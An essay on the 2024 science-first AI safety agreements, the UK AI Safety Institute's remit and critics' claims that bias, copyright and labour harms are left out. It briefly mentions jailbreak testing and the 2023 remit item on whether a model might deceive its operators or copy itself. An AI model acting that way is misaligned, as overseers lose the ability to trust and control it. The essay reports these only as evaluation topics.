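# Science-first AI safety and the ethical and social harms it may leave out

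## The science-first agreements and the criticism of them

In 2024 a group of governments agreed to treat the safety of artificial intelligence as a matter for research, testing and measurement, and called this work the "science of AI safety". The UK and the United States set out a joint programme in a memorandum of understanding on 1 April. On 21 May ten countries and the European Union endorsed a similar programme in the Seoul Statement of Intent. The approach is science-first because it puts technical evidence and shared test methods ahead of agreement on ethical principles or legal duties. Trade unions, human rights groups, academics and a House of Lords committee have criticised it, or the British policy it grew from. They say it draws attention away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance, the unlicensed use of creative work and the dismissal of workers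 by algorithm. Defenders reply that other bodies deal with those harms, or that technical and ethical work can go on together.

### Institutes and evaluations

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that all three were government bodies centred on technical staff, with mandates deliberately limited to little more than the safety of advanced systems. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, counted eight institutes by November 2025 and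 judged only the British one well resourced. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is still known as AISI.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators write a set of tasks, run the model on them and score the results. In its early rounds, AISI tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and carry out sequences of actions on their own. It also tried to "jailbreak" them, or get past the safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful material. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and look for faults. Araujo and colleagues see both as appealing in practice because a pass or a fail should lead to a step decided in advance.

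In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, British ministers gave their reasons for starting with tests. They pointed out that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments can use. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the institute would move discussion on from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the empirical. Ministers also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

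Testing also had a diplomatic advantage, though the evidence that this was a motive is indirect. Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as "a shared language for decision-makers on AI safety", and they think that institutes without regulatory powers avoided a good deal of political trouble. Two governments can agree on how to measure a model's skill at writing malicious code while disagreeing about what an employer owes a dismissed worker, or what a developer owes an author. In May 2024 the EU and the UK had very different laws: the EU was bringing in rules for its whole AI market and the UK was not. What a national institute should do remained "very much up to the interpretation of each", according to *The AI Safety Institute Network* by the think tank ICFG. Even on these loose terms, agreement was limited. China signed the declaration at Bletchley but not the one at Seoul, according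 to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation.

### The UK-US memorandum

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. The next day, the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note on the memorandum's "key elements".

The general clause of that note gives the two institutes the aim of "an interoperable programme of work and approach to safety research". Interoperable means that one institute could use the other's tests and trust its results. Under the specific clauses, the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the underlying methods, infrastructure and processes, which matters because two teams that prompt or score the same model differently can get different results. They plan at least one joint test, on a publicly accessible model. They will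 collaborate on technical research into frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They also intend to exchange staff and, within the limits of national law and contracts, to share information. Both governments intend to work with others on international standards for safety testing, and on further standards for the "development, deployment, and use" of frontier models.

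The note does not mention ethical principles, rights, copyright, bias or employment. Its only reference to workers is that the two sides may exchange staff from their institutes.

Some of the wording could include these harms. One stated purpose of the research is "to facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment on AI safety and security". A sociotechnical view treats the model and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system, so the subject could well include a biased hiring tool or an unlawful use of training data. But the two governments did not define the phrase or attach any activity to it. The clause on standards is also broad. A standard for the use of frontier models could cover discriminatory results, although nothing in the note requires it to. And since the note is a summary, the memorandum itself may cover topics that the note omits. The safest reading is that these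 harms were not among the points that the UK government thought worth telling the public.

### The Seoul texts

Seven weeks later, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It extends the bilateral programme to a larger group, in looser language. Its signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the United States and the EU.

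The signatories begin by affirming that international coordination matters "to advance the science of AI safety", and they commend the institutes and similar bodies (paragraphs 1 and 2). In paragraph 2.2, they say they want shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". That report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is a survey of the research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Paragraph 2.3 covers interoperable methods. Paragraph 2.4 lists steps such as exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and having shared technical resources. The signatories also intend to promote international standards and "evidence-based approaches to AI safety" (2.5), and they state an ambition to form a network (paragraph 3). These are all intentions,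 and the steps in 2.4 are ones that cooperation "may include".

Like the note on the memorandum, this text does not mention ethical principles, rights, copyright, bias or employment. But critics of narrow testing could hold governments to three of its phrases. The evidence should be "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible" (2.1), and evidence that left out law and social science would hardly be interdisciplinary. The aim of the science is that "the benefits of AI development and deployment are shared equitably around the globe" (2.1), a principle of distribution that no test of a model could establish. The text also refers to "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" (2.4). Such monitoring happens after release, among real users, and could detect a wrongful loan refusal as easily as a cyber-attack, though the text does not specify which harms count.

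The Statement is also an annex, and reading it alone gives a lopsided picture of what happened at Seoul. The same leaders attached it to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), in which they called for cooperation to protect "the rule of law and human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy". They also treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", asked for frameworks that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity", and promised to include civil society in the conversation. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU added a longer Ministerial Statement. The Australian government reprinted all three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They compare with the memorandum as follows.

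| Subject | Note on the memorandum | Statement of Intent | Declaration | Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Absent | Absent | A goal of cooperation | A body of law to act consistently with; something AI may help protect |
| Bias or discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent, though gender diversity appears | Absent, though tests should consider cultural and linguistic diversity |
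| Copyright | Absent | Absent | Absent, though human creativity appears | Part of the legal framework for innovation |
| Employment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Lighter burdens on employees, and retraining; nothing on job losses |

Governments at Seoul did address rights, copyright and work, contrary to the charge that they forgot them, but no form of the word "bias" occurs in any of the three summit texts. It is more telling that ministers placed both copyright and work under the heading "Innovation". Copyright appears in a clause on the frameworks that governments should "consider". On work, ministers said that AI should "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety", and they welcomed efforts to explore how the workforce "can be upskilled and reskilled to be confident users and developers of AI". On inclusion, they recognised "that the benefits of AI should be shared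 equitably", including with vulnerable groups.

The language is different under "Safety", where ministers open with "the full spectrum of AI risks" and with principles such as privacy, accountability and human oversight. But the risks they go on to specify are severe ones, meaning help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human control. They planned to identify thresholds for those risks, the levels at which a risk becomes severe unless somebody reduces it, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They set no deadline for any other harm. The UK government titled its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* and put innovation and inclusivity third in its list of results.

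### The criticism as an argument

The critics were mostly writing about the Bletchley summit and the British institute, not these agreements. Three of the four main criticisms predate the memorandum, and the fourth came out four days before the Seoul Statement. They are still relevant to the 2024 agreements, which extended the same programme abroad. In her statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan described the memorandum as a way for the institutes to "follow through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit".

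The criticism conflates two charges, omission and displacement, that need different evidence. Omission means that a harm is missing from a text, a remit or a test, which anyone can check by reading. Displacement means that a harm gets less attention, money or legislation than it would have had, because the technical work exists or because officials framed the problem as they did. Showing displacement requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Either can occur without the other. An air traffic treaty omits copyright without displacing it, and a summit text can mention copyright while all the money and deadlines go to other issues.

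No single critic laid out the whole argument. Assembled from their several contributions, it goes like this:

1. Governments made testing, shared methods and technical standards the centre of their cooperation on AI safety.
2. Tests of models detect some harms well. They do badly with harms that depend on how people use a system, on what those people are owed, or on who gets to decide.
3. The agreements leave out rights, bias, copyright and employment.
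4. Governments have limited money, staff and legislative time for AI, and their description of the problem steers where these go.
5. No other body makes up the difference.
6. Therefore these harms get less attention, money or legal protection than they would have had without the science-first approach.

The third premise is the charge of omission, and the conclusion is the charge of displacement. The texts support the first premise. They also support the third for the Statement of Intent and for the memorandum, as summarised, but only partly for the summit as a whole. For the other premises, the critics offer their own evidence.

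The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* makes the fullest early case about the limits of testing. Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, wrote it in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. They were reacting to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, and its drive to hire technical experts. They drew their examples from other technologies. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in cars at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic. These examples support a narrower conclusion than Vallor and Luger draw. In both, specialists measured the wrong population, and broader measurements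 would have exposed the fault, which is an argument for better testing by a more mixed team. Their other point is harder to answer with a test. The summit's organisers wanted to prevent "significant harm" and to keep AI in line with "our values and intentions", and Vallor and Luger asked which technical expert could say what makes a harm significant, or whose values were meant.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, examined the limits of AI evaluations in the blog post *Safety first?* (2024). Its researchers interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society, as well as safety experts in fields such as pharmaceuticals. They reported that developers can game a test by training the model on its questions, or by choosing which tests to report. They also reported that a small change to a product after testing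 can undo the safety features that the evaluators saw. Because a model's safety depends on where people use it, they argued, tests of GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used as an example, reveal little about an app built on it. Specialists in system safety, who manage hazards across people and organisations as well as machines, hold a similar view. Most relevant to this dispute, the researchers found that current methods prioritise certain risks and are "particularly poorly suited" to showing how AI systems affect minoritised groups. This evidence comes from expert interviews, and the blog post gives no measurements of the gap. The researchers still supported testing, but wanted it to cover particular products in particular settings and to be backed by legal powers.

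The best-known criticism is an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, dated 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. More than a hundred organisations and individuals signed, including Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) by Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data. The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most. Their examples of harm were "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for a loan, predictive policing, and artists being "squeezed out" by large technology companies.

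The letter is only loosely a forerunner of later writing on the technical framing of AI safety (the habit of describing a problem as a property of a model that experts can test and engineers can fix). Its signatories objected to a closed guest list and to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, but not to measurement, and Donelan's promise to move from speculation to evidence partly addressed their concerns. Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) does attack "technical fixes", but these are AI systems that states adopt to deal with social problems, often to cut costs. The letter is good evidence that unions and rights groups felt shut out of setting the agenda, but it offers little evidence about what tests can and cannot find.

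Critics who claim that attention is scarce and that safety had taken too much of it can cite *Large language models and generative AI* (2 February 2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which took evidence from 41 expert witnesses. The committee concluded that ministers had come to focus too much on "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and supported this with a chronology of 2023. A taskforce that ministers had launched in the spring to build British capability and encourage adoption had become a safety institute by November. In July the government disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it since 2019, and in September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The new institute had £100 million to spend over two financial years. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said that the government's work remained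 balanced, and the committee noted several programmes that supported her view, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI.

This is the closest any of the four criticisms comes to evidence of displacement, but it does not show that displacement happened. The safety work grew as the advisory bodies closed, but Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the closures were about agility and did not reflect a loss of interest in responsible innovation. The two sums of money are for single items and are not totals for their fields.

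The "rebalance" the committee asked for also included better protection for copyright holders, better methods for finding bias, and the inclusion of ethicists and social scientists among AISI's advisers. But the committee put more emphasis on opportunities: computing power, skills, university spin-out companies and commercial success. It still supported testing, and called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, opened the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) that November with a warning that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation". She named competition, proportionate regulation and copyright as the key findings, and gave discrimination and bias a single sentence. This complicates the displacement argument, which assumes that attention not spent on safety science would have gone to rights and work. In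 Westminster, the main competing priority was economic growth, which might have helped authors somewhat without helping people who face discrimination.

The remaining premise is that nobody else addresses the harms that the science-first agreements leave out. It had some support in Britain, where the Lords committee found that the government was relying on existing sector regulators but was slow to give them the means to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that AISI could not block a release or impose conditions on one, and cited press reports that three of the four leading developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. The premise looks much weaker in the EU, which endorsed the Seoul Statement while also legislating on other issues through its AI Act. According to Araujo and colleagues, the Act's requirements for companies that provide general-purpose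 models include a policy for complying with copyright law and a summary of the training data.

One reply is that an institute works best with a narrow job, and that ministries, regulators and courts are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own fields. The other is that ethicists and social scientists can help design the research from the start, as Vallor and Luger proposed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise argues for joint work between the two research communities.

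A division of labour fails if no body is responsible for a harm, or if the responsible body lacks money or powers. Joint work achieves little if the ethicists arrive after the engineers have chosen what to test. Araujo and colleagues, who accept that the first institutes left subjects out on purpose, suggest as a modest remedy that each institute could publish its ranked priorities and the criteria behind them, so that outsiders can see which problems it means to take up later.

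## How a definition of safety decides which harms count

Every institute's mandate depends on an earlier decision about what "safety" covers, and that decision can exclude a harm before anyone writes a test. Whoever defines safety makes three choices, often without noticing. They choose what to examine, such as a model. They choose what kind of harm to look for, which in work on frontier AI is usually severe harm arising from what the model can do. They also choose what kind of remedy to seek, usually a technical fix. A harm gets attention only if it fits all three choices.

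Different definitions of safety can count quite different harms. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Safety in the Blueprint involves limits on data use, independent audits and action on discrimination, while in the bill it means preventing mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

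The glossary of the first full International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter. The definition of a system leaves out the people using it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticised both definitions. Dobbe also noted that the report lists copyright and labour markets among the risks, but that its chapters on reducing risk deal mainly with technical methods. The report is therefore narrower in the remedies it covers than in the harms it lists.

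### One chatbot and its harms

An invented case illustrates the three choices. A company trains a chatbot on books it has not licensed. It pays an outsourcing firm whose workers spend their days labelling violent and abusive text so engineers can build a filter. A retailer buys the chatbot to answer customers and six months later dismisses half of its customer service staff.

| Harm | What a test of the model could register | What would need another kind of study |
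|---|---|---|
| The chatbot helps a user to make a weapon | Whether its instructions are usable, and how easily a user gets past the filter | Whether the user could obtain the materials |
| It prints long passages from a novel | Whether the passages come out, and how closely they match | Whether the author agreed, and what the law says she is owed |
| The company used the novel, but the chatbot never repeats it | At most, a statistical hint that the novel was in the training data | The company's records of what it copied and paid for |
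| Labelling the text distresses the workers, and the pay is poor | Nothing | The supply chain: contracts, wages and health |
| Customers who write non-standard English get worse answers | The difference in quality | Whether those customers lost money or gave up |
| Wrong answers about refunds reach customers | The error rate on a sample of questions | Whether anyone at the retailer still checks the answers |
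| Staff lose their jobs | Which of their tasks the chatbot can do | The workplace: who decided, on what terms, and what the alternatives were |

If safety is defined as a property of the model, it leaves out the harms to the labellers and the dismissed staff, because the chatbot's answers are the same however their employers treated them. Perversely, the work that harms the labellers raises the chatbot's safety score, because it improves the filter. If only severe harms count, the definition also leaves out the copied passages and the uneven answers, although a test could have measured both. If the remedy has to be technical, the definition excludes royalties, sick pay and redundancy terms. Of the seven harms, only the weapon counts under all three choices.

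The chatbot gives as many wrong answers about refunds after the dismissals as before, but more of them reach customers because the people who used to catch them are gone. Someone who examined only the model or only the staffing plan would see nothing dangerous.

### Safety as a property of whole systems

Engineers met this kind of problem in the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) recounts that the US Air Force had blamed pilots for most of its crashes, but its new ballistic missiles had no pilots, and four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Each engineer had looked after the safety of one part, and nobody had noticed problems where the parts met. Leveson defines system safety, the discipline that grew out of these programmes, as the use of analysis, design and management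 procedures to find hazards, assess them, and remove or control them. *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, a set of Leveson's lecture slides, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions.

Her clearest example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water to cool the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. No component had failed, and testing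 each one would have found nothing wrong. Leveson writes that the solution was to change the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve.

Dobbe applies this reasoning to AI in three steps. First, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, its users and the rules they work under, so nobody can establish it by examining a model. Second, safety differs from reliability, which is a property of a component. A highly accurate facial recognition system can serve a government that wants to persecute a minority, and it does more damage the better it works. Airlines fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Third, developers cannot add safety to a finished model. They usually adjust the model with human ratings of its answers or put filters around it. Dobbe accepts that this may make a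 model more reliable, but argues that engineers should start from what is needed where people will use the system and derive the model's requirements from that. Leveson gives a practical reason for starting early, citing one estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions in a project's first phases.

Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron", since nobody can specify the setting of a product meant for every setting. Part of this follows from the definition alone, because if only systems can be safe, no model is safe, whatever the evidence about it. Dobbe wrote the brief within about a week of the report it answers, and offers no figures on whether redesigned systems cause fewer losses than filtered models. Context also matters more for some harms than for others. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous in almost any product, so a government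 can learn a good deal about that risk by testing the model, but much less about the risks involving refunds.

Analysing a whole system rather than only a model does not settle whose losses count, a further difficulty that affects the labour and copyright cases most. In the slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts pollution, damage to reputation and "legal entanglements" as losses, as well as death and injury. But she defines an accident there as an "undesired and unplanned event", which excludes the dismissals because the retailer planned and wanted them. She also lists legal entanglements among the harms to a business, so an analyst working for the chatbot company might record the unlicensed books as a risk of being sued and leave out the authors' loss.

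### Old mistakes in new systems

Researchers trying to make algorithms fair had already run into the problem of defining what they study too narrowly. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) blamed abstraction, the habit of treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. Computer scientists learn abstraction in their first course, and it makes software reusable, but Selbst and colleagues argue that it leads them into five traps in social settings.

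"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the framing trap as a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Its example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. The software's makers may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if courts use the recommended thresholds. But a judge decides who goes to jail, and judges follow such scores inconsistently. If a judge overrides the score more often for one group, the guarantee may not limit disparities in who is jailed, even though the software works as its makers described.

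The portability trap is to move a tool between settings where its mistakes have different consequences. An employer who wrongly shortlists an applicant wastes an interview, while a court that wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk may keep an innocent person locked up. The formalism trap is to reduce a contested idea to a formula. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be lawful, and the two cannot be distinguished by outcomes alone. The ripple effect trap is to forget that a tool changes how the people around it behave, as when judges start to defer to a score because it looks rigorous. The solutionism trap is to start with the technology and never ask whether to build it.

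Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and earlier sociology, and they did not measure how often people fall into the traps. Their argument is relevant here because it criticizes a field whose whole subject was bias, so an institute could add bias to its remit and still overlook the judge.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the object as large as they can. (The title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, and AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They count procurement, staff incentives, review procedures and economic pressures as parts of an AI system, which would bring in the chatbot's whole history. From past disasters they draw six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned:

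- Organisations underestimate risk when knowledge of it is scattered, as NASA did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded.
- Commercial incentives weaken safety work. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was evidence enough for the 737 MAX, where it worked differently and pilots did not know.
- Constant haste eats into safety margins, as at Chernobyl.
- Managers who dislike bad news do not get it. When an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt Silicon Valley Bank, its risk staff changed the assumptions in the model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
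- Safe components do not make a safe system.
- Designers push responsibility onto the people who operate a system. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch it.

All six could apply to the retailer, whose remaining staff may be held responsible for refunds they had no time to check. But Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that ended in disaster and left out firms that rushed and hid bad news without one, so we can't tell from the list how much each fault raises the risk. They acknowledge that few researchers have checked whether popular remedies, such as documenting data sets, make anything safer. A single well-documented case like the reactor is still enough to support the narrower point that sound parts can make an unsafe whole.

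### A definition that includes everything

Dobbe and Kroll and colleagues broaden the object of safety, while the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) broaden the kinds of harm it covers. *What Is AI Safety?* proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Under this definition, bias, loss of privacy and economic harm belong as fully as bioterrorism does. The paper specifically mentions harm to data workers and the use of artists' work without consent, so every row of the chatbot table would qualify.

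They reject two narrower definitions. The first, which they find in mission statements, research papers and forum posts, confines AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems. They argue that it separates problems that the science treats together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, and most technical safety research uses present models anyway. The second definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license developers, although both aim to reduce harm. This objection applies to anyone who requires AI safety work to use engineering methods, but it is much weaker against Dobbe's advice that AI developers should learn from engineers.

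If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, the problem is a narrow use of the term "safety", not science or measurement. Governments can test for more than weapons, and a study of labellers' health is as empirical as a study of malicious code. Critics of the science-first approach could then ask for more science, from more disciplines.

But their paper does not show that the field already works this way. They use conceptual engineering, which means working out which concept it would be best to have. Their own evidence is that researchers who profess the broad definition often act on a narrow one, which supports the charge of omission. Their argument that the broad definition would reduce harm is also weaker than it looks, because they compare three imaginary research communities and stipulate that the one using their definition funds projects purely on how much harm each would prevent. A community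 that did this would do well almost regardless of what it called its work.

Even the broad definition leaves some matters out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about harm, and they treat justice for people whom AI has already harmed as a separate goal. An author might object that a company had no right to copy her novel even if she never lost a sale, and the retailer's staff might object that nobody consulted them.

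In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) worries about defining safety broadly. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, defined AI safety to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. He feared that people who framed labour and civil rights as safety issues would get only the remedies associated with safety, such as audits, standards and reporting duties. He compared this with the Truman administration's presentation of protection from racist mobs as a "right to safety". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that policy became a programme to modernise the police and helped to fill America's prisons. One episode from the history of policing proves little about AI, but Chen identifies a gap in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, which widens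 the range of harms and leaves it to others to widen the range of remedies. The dismissed staff, for example, could get an audit of the chatbot when they wanted a say in the decision.

### Safety technology as a way around regulation

In the accounts so far, harms are left out because of habit or professional training. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make the stronger charge that companies use protective technologies to escape regulation. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to get round copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which reduces the burden of an existing law, from change, which secures a more favourable one.

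Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance are mostly privacy tools. In federated learning, a model trains on people's own devices, so the company never collects the data in one place. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that such tools would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on data sets, or to give direct access to the data. Synthetic data, which a model generates, is another means of avoidance. If the chatbot company trained a second chatbot entirely on the output of the first, it could argue that the new training text has no human author, and so no copyright, although everything in it derives from the unlicensed books.

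The examples of change include the evaluations at the centre of the 2024 agreements. OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2024 both described the science of evaluating AI risks as "nascent". Anthropic, writing about SB 1047, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their voluntary commitments but too immature to support a law, and that each new round of research lets them keep making both claims. They also argue that alignment techniques in which one model judges another's answers make the human labour in training less visible, so regulators are less likely to ask about it.

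Proving the charge requires showing that companies used safety technology as an argument against rules, and that the rules were weaker as a result. The companies' own statements document the first part well, but the second is not well documented. The final AI Act gave privacy tools no explicit exemption, though Yew and Judge observe that its requirement to summarise training data makes allowance for trade secrets. Google also asked for open-source software to fall outside the Act, and legislators did exempt much of it, but that does not show whose arguments persuaded them. Much of the paper concerns what a technology "can" do for a company that wants to avoid the law.

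Yew and Judge do not claim that the tools fail to protect people, and a company may adopt encryption both to protect customers and to reduce its legal exposure. The argument from immaturity may also be sincere, and even correct. A legislature that writes an unreliable test into law may be stuck with it for years, while a company can revise its own policy in weeks. That is a reason to be cautious about statutes that depend on evaluations, but a duty to pay authors or consult staff would not depend on one.

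### What a boundary is for

People who run tests reply that if safety covers every harm and a system includes every institution around it, a team with a fixed budget has no way to choose what to work on, and no test can be complete. Several of the critics concede much of this. Selbst and colleagues write that designing for every social circumstance is "an overwhelming and impossible task", and that including the whole network of people and things within the system's boundary would destroy the benefits of abstraction. Kroll and colleagues admit that narrow technical fixes persist partly because they are easier to score, and that any analysis, including their own kind, is valid only within the frame the analyst sets.

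Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field can still have priorities, and that work on catastrophes would come first if it prevented the most harm. This usefully separates what belongs to the field from what the field should do next. But it does not settle how to rank the work, because nobody has a common unit for comparing a small chance of a pandemic with the certain loss of several hundred jobs.

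Selbst and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which is to draw the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, and to state what lies outside it. For the retailer, that might mean counting the wrong answers that reach customers before and after the dismissals. This bounded test would give a clear result and detect a harm that examining the chatbot alone could not. Authors and labellers would still be outside the boundary, and the people running the test would have to say so.

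## How official remits changed between 2023 and 2026

When a government writes a public body's remit, it decides which harms the body will cover. The remit determines whom the body hires, what it tests and what it reports, and ministers can change it quickly without new evidence about the harms they add or remove. British ministers included bias in AISI's remit in 2023 and removed it in February 2025, and both times they presented the institute's work as science.

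### The remit of 2023

In AISI's founding paper, the UK government set out four areas for the first evaluations: whether models could help malicious users with weapons or cyber-attacks, how well companies' safeguards held, whether a model might deceive its operators or copy itself, and "societal impacts". The last area covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, effects on democracy and on trust in institutions, "biased outputs and reasoning", and systemic discrimination.

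Evaluators would do part of this social research after a model's release, using data on how people used it and reports of incidents. This would have partly met the Ada Lovelace Institute's later call for tests of products in real settings. Ministers suggested that AISI might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, as well as "multidisciplinary sociotechnical evaluations" of effects too diffuse for an ordinary test. They also raised the idea of a procedure for academics and the public to report harm from AI products already in use. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke of exploring risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

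A government that put testing first saw no difficulty in testing for bias, which counts against the view that a science-first approach inherently excludes harms like bias.

The promise was loose, though. Ministers wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and that the institute "may" pursue the research projects. Copyright and employment were not among the four areas, although Michelle Donelan warned in her foreword that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology. AISI's early rounds of testing mostly covered the three areas other than societal impacts. The institute did some social research in this period, including a study, published in September 2024, of whether people want AI to be more human-like.

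### The turn to security

Peter Kyle became technology secretary after Labour won the general election of July 2024. He announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it ten days later in a written statement, published by UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said the team dealt with serious security risks, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

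Kyle (2025) made this description a rule for the institute's future work in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He told her that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

Kyle's claim of continuity fits what AISI had mostly tested, but it contradicts the founding paper, in which his predecessors listed bias and discrimination by name. When he speaks of "deciding what counts" as bias, he presents it as a matter of judgement that scientists should not settle. But the 2023 plan was to measure biased outputs, which requires a working definition, not a ruling on what the law or the public should accept. AISI's staff make similar choices when they decide how much help with a weapon is too much.

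He also said in his defence that his department dealt with bias separately, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition for remedies to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that a system is fit for use.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that this was enough. He objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that "any attention to bias in AI applications has been explicitly cut out" of AISI's scope. He pointed out that the government had earlier promised to deal with these risks through AISI, and said it was unclear whether it still planned to deal with them elsewhere. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that more such scandals could turn the public against AI.

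Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was particularly worried about training data, and argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies use, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. Birtwistle's complaint is more precise, because anyone can check whether another body took over the work. Dudfield's assumes that AISI would have seriously examined training data, which the founding paper had offered only as a possibility.

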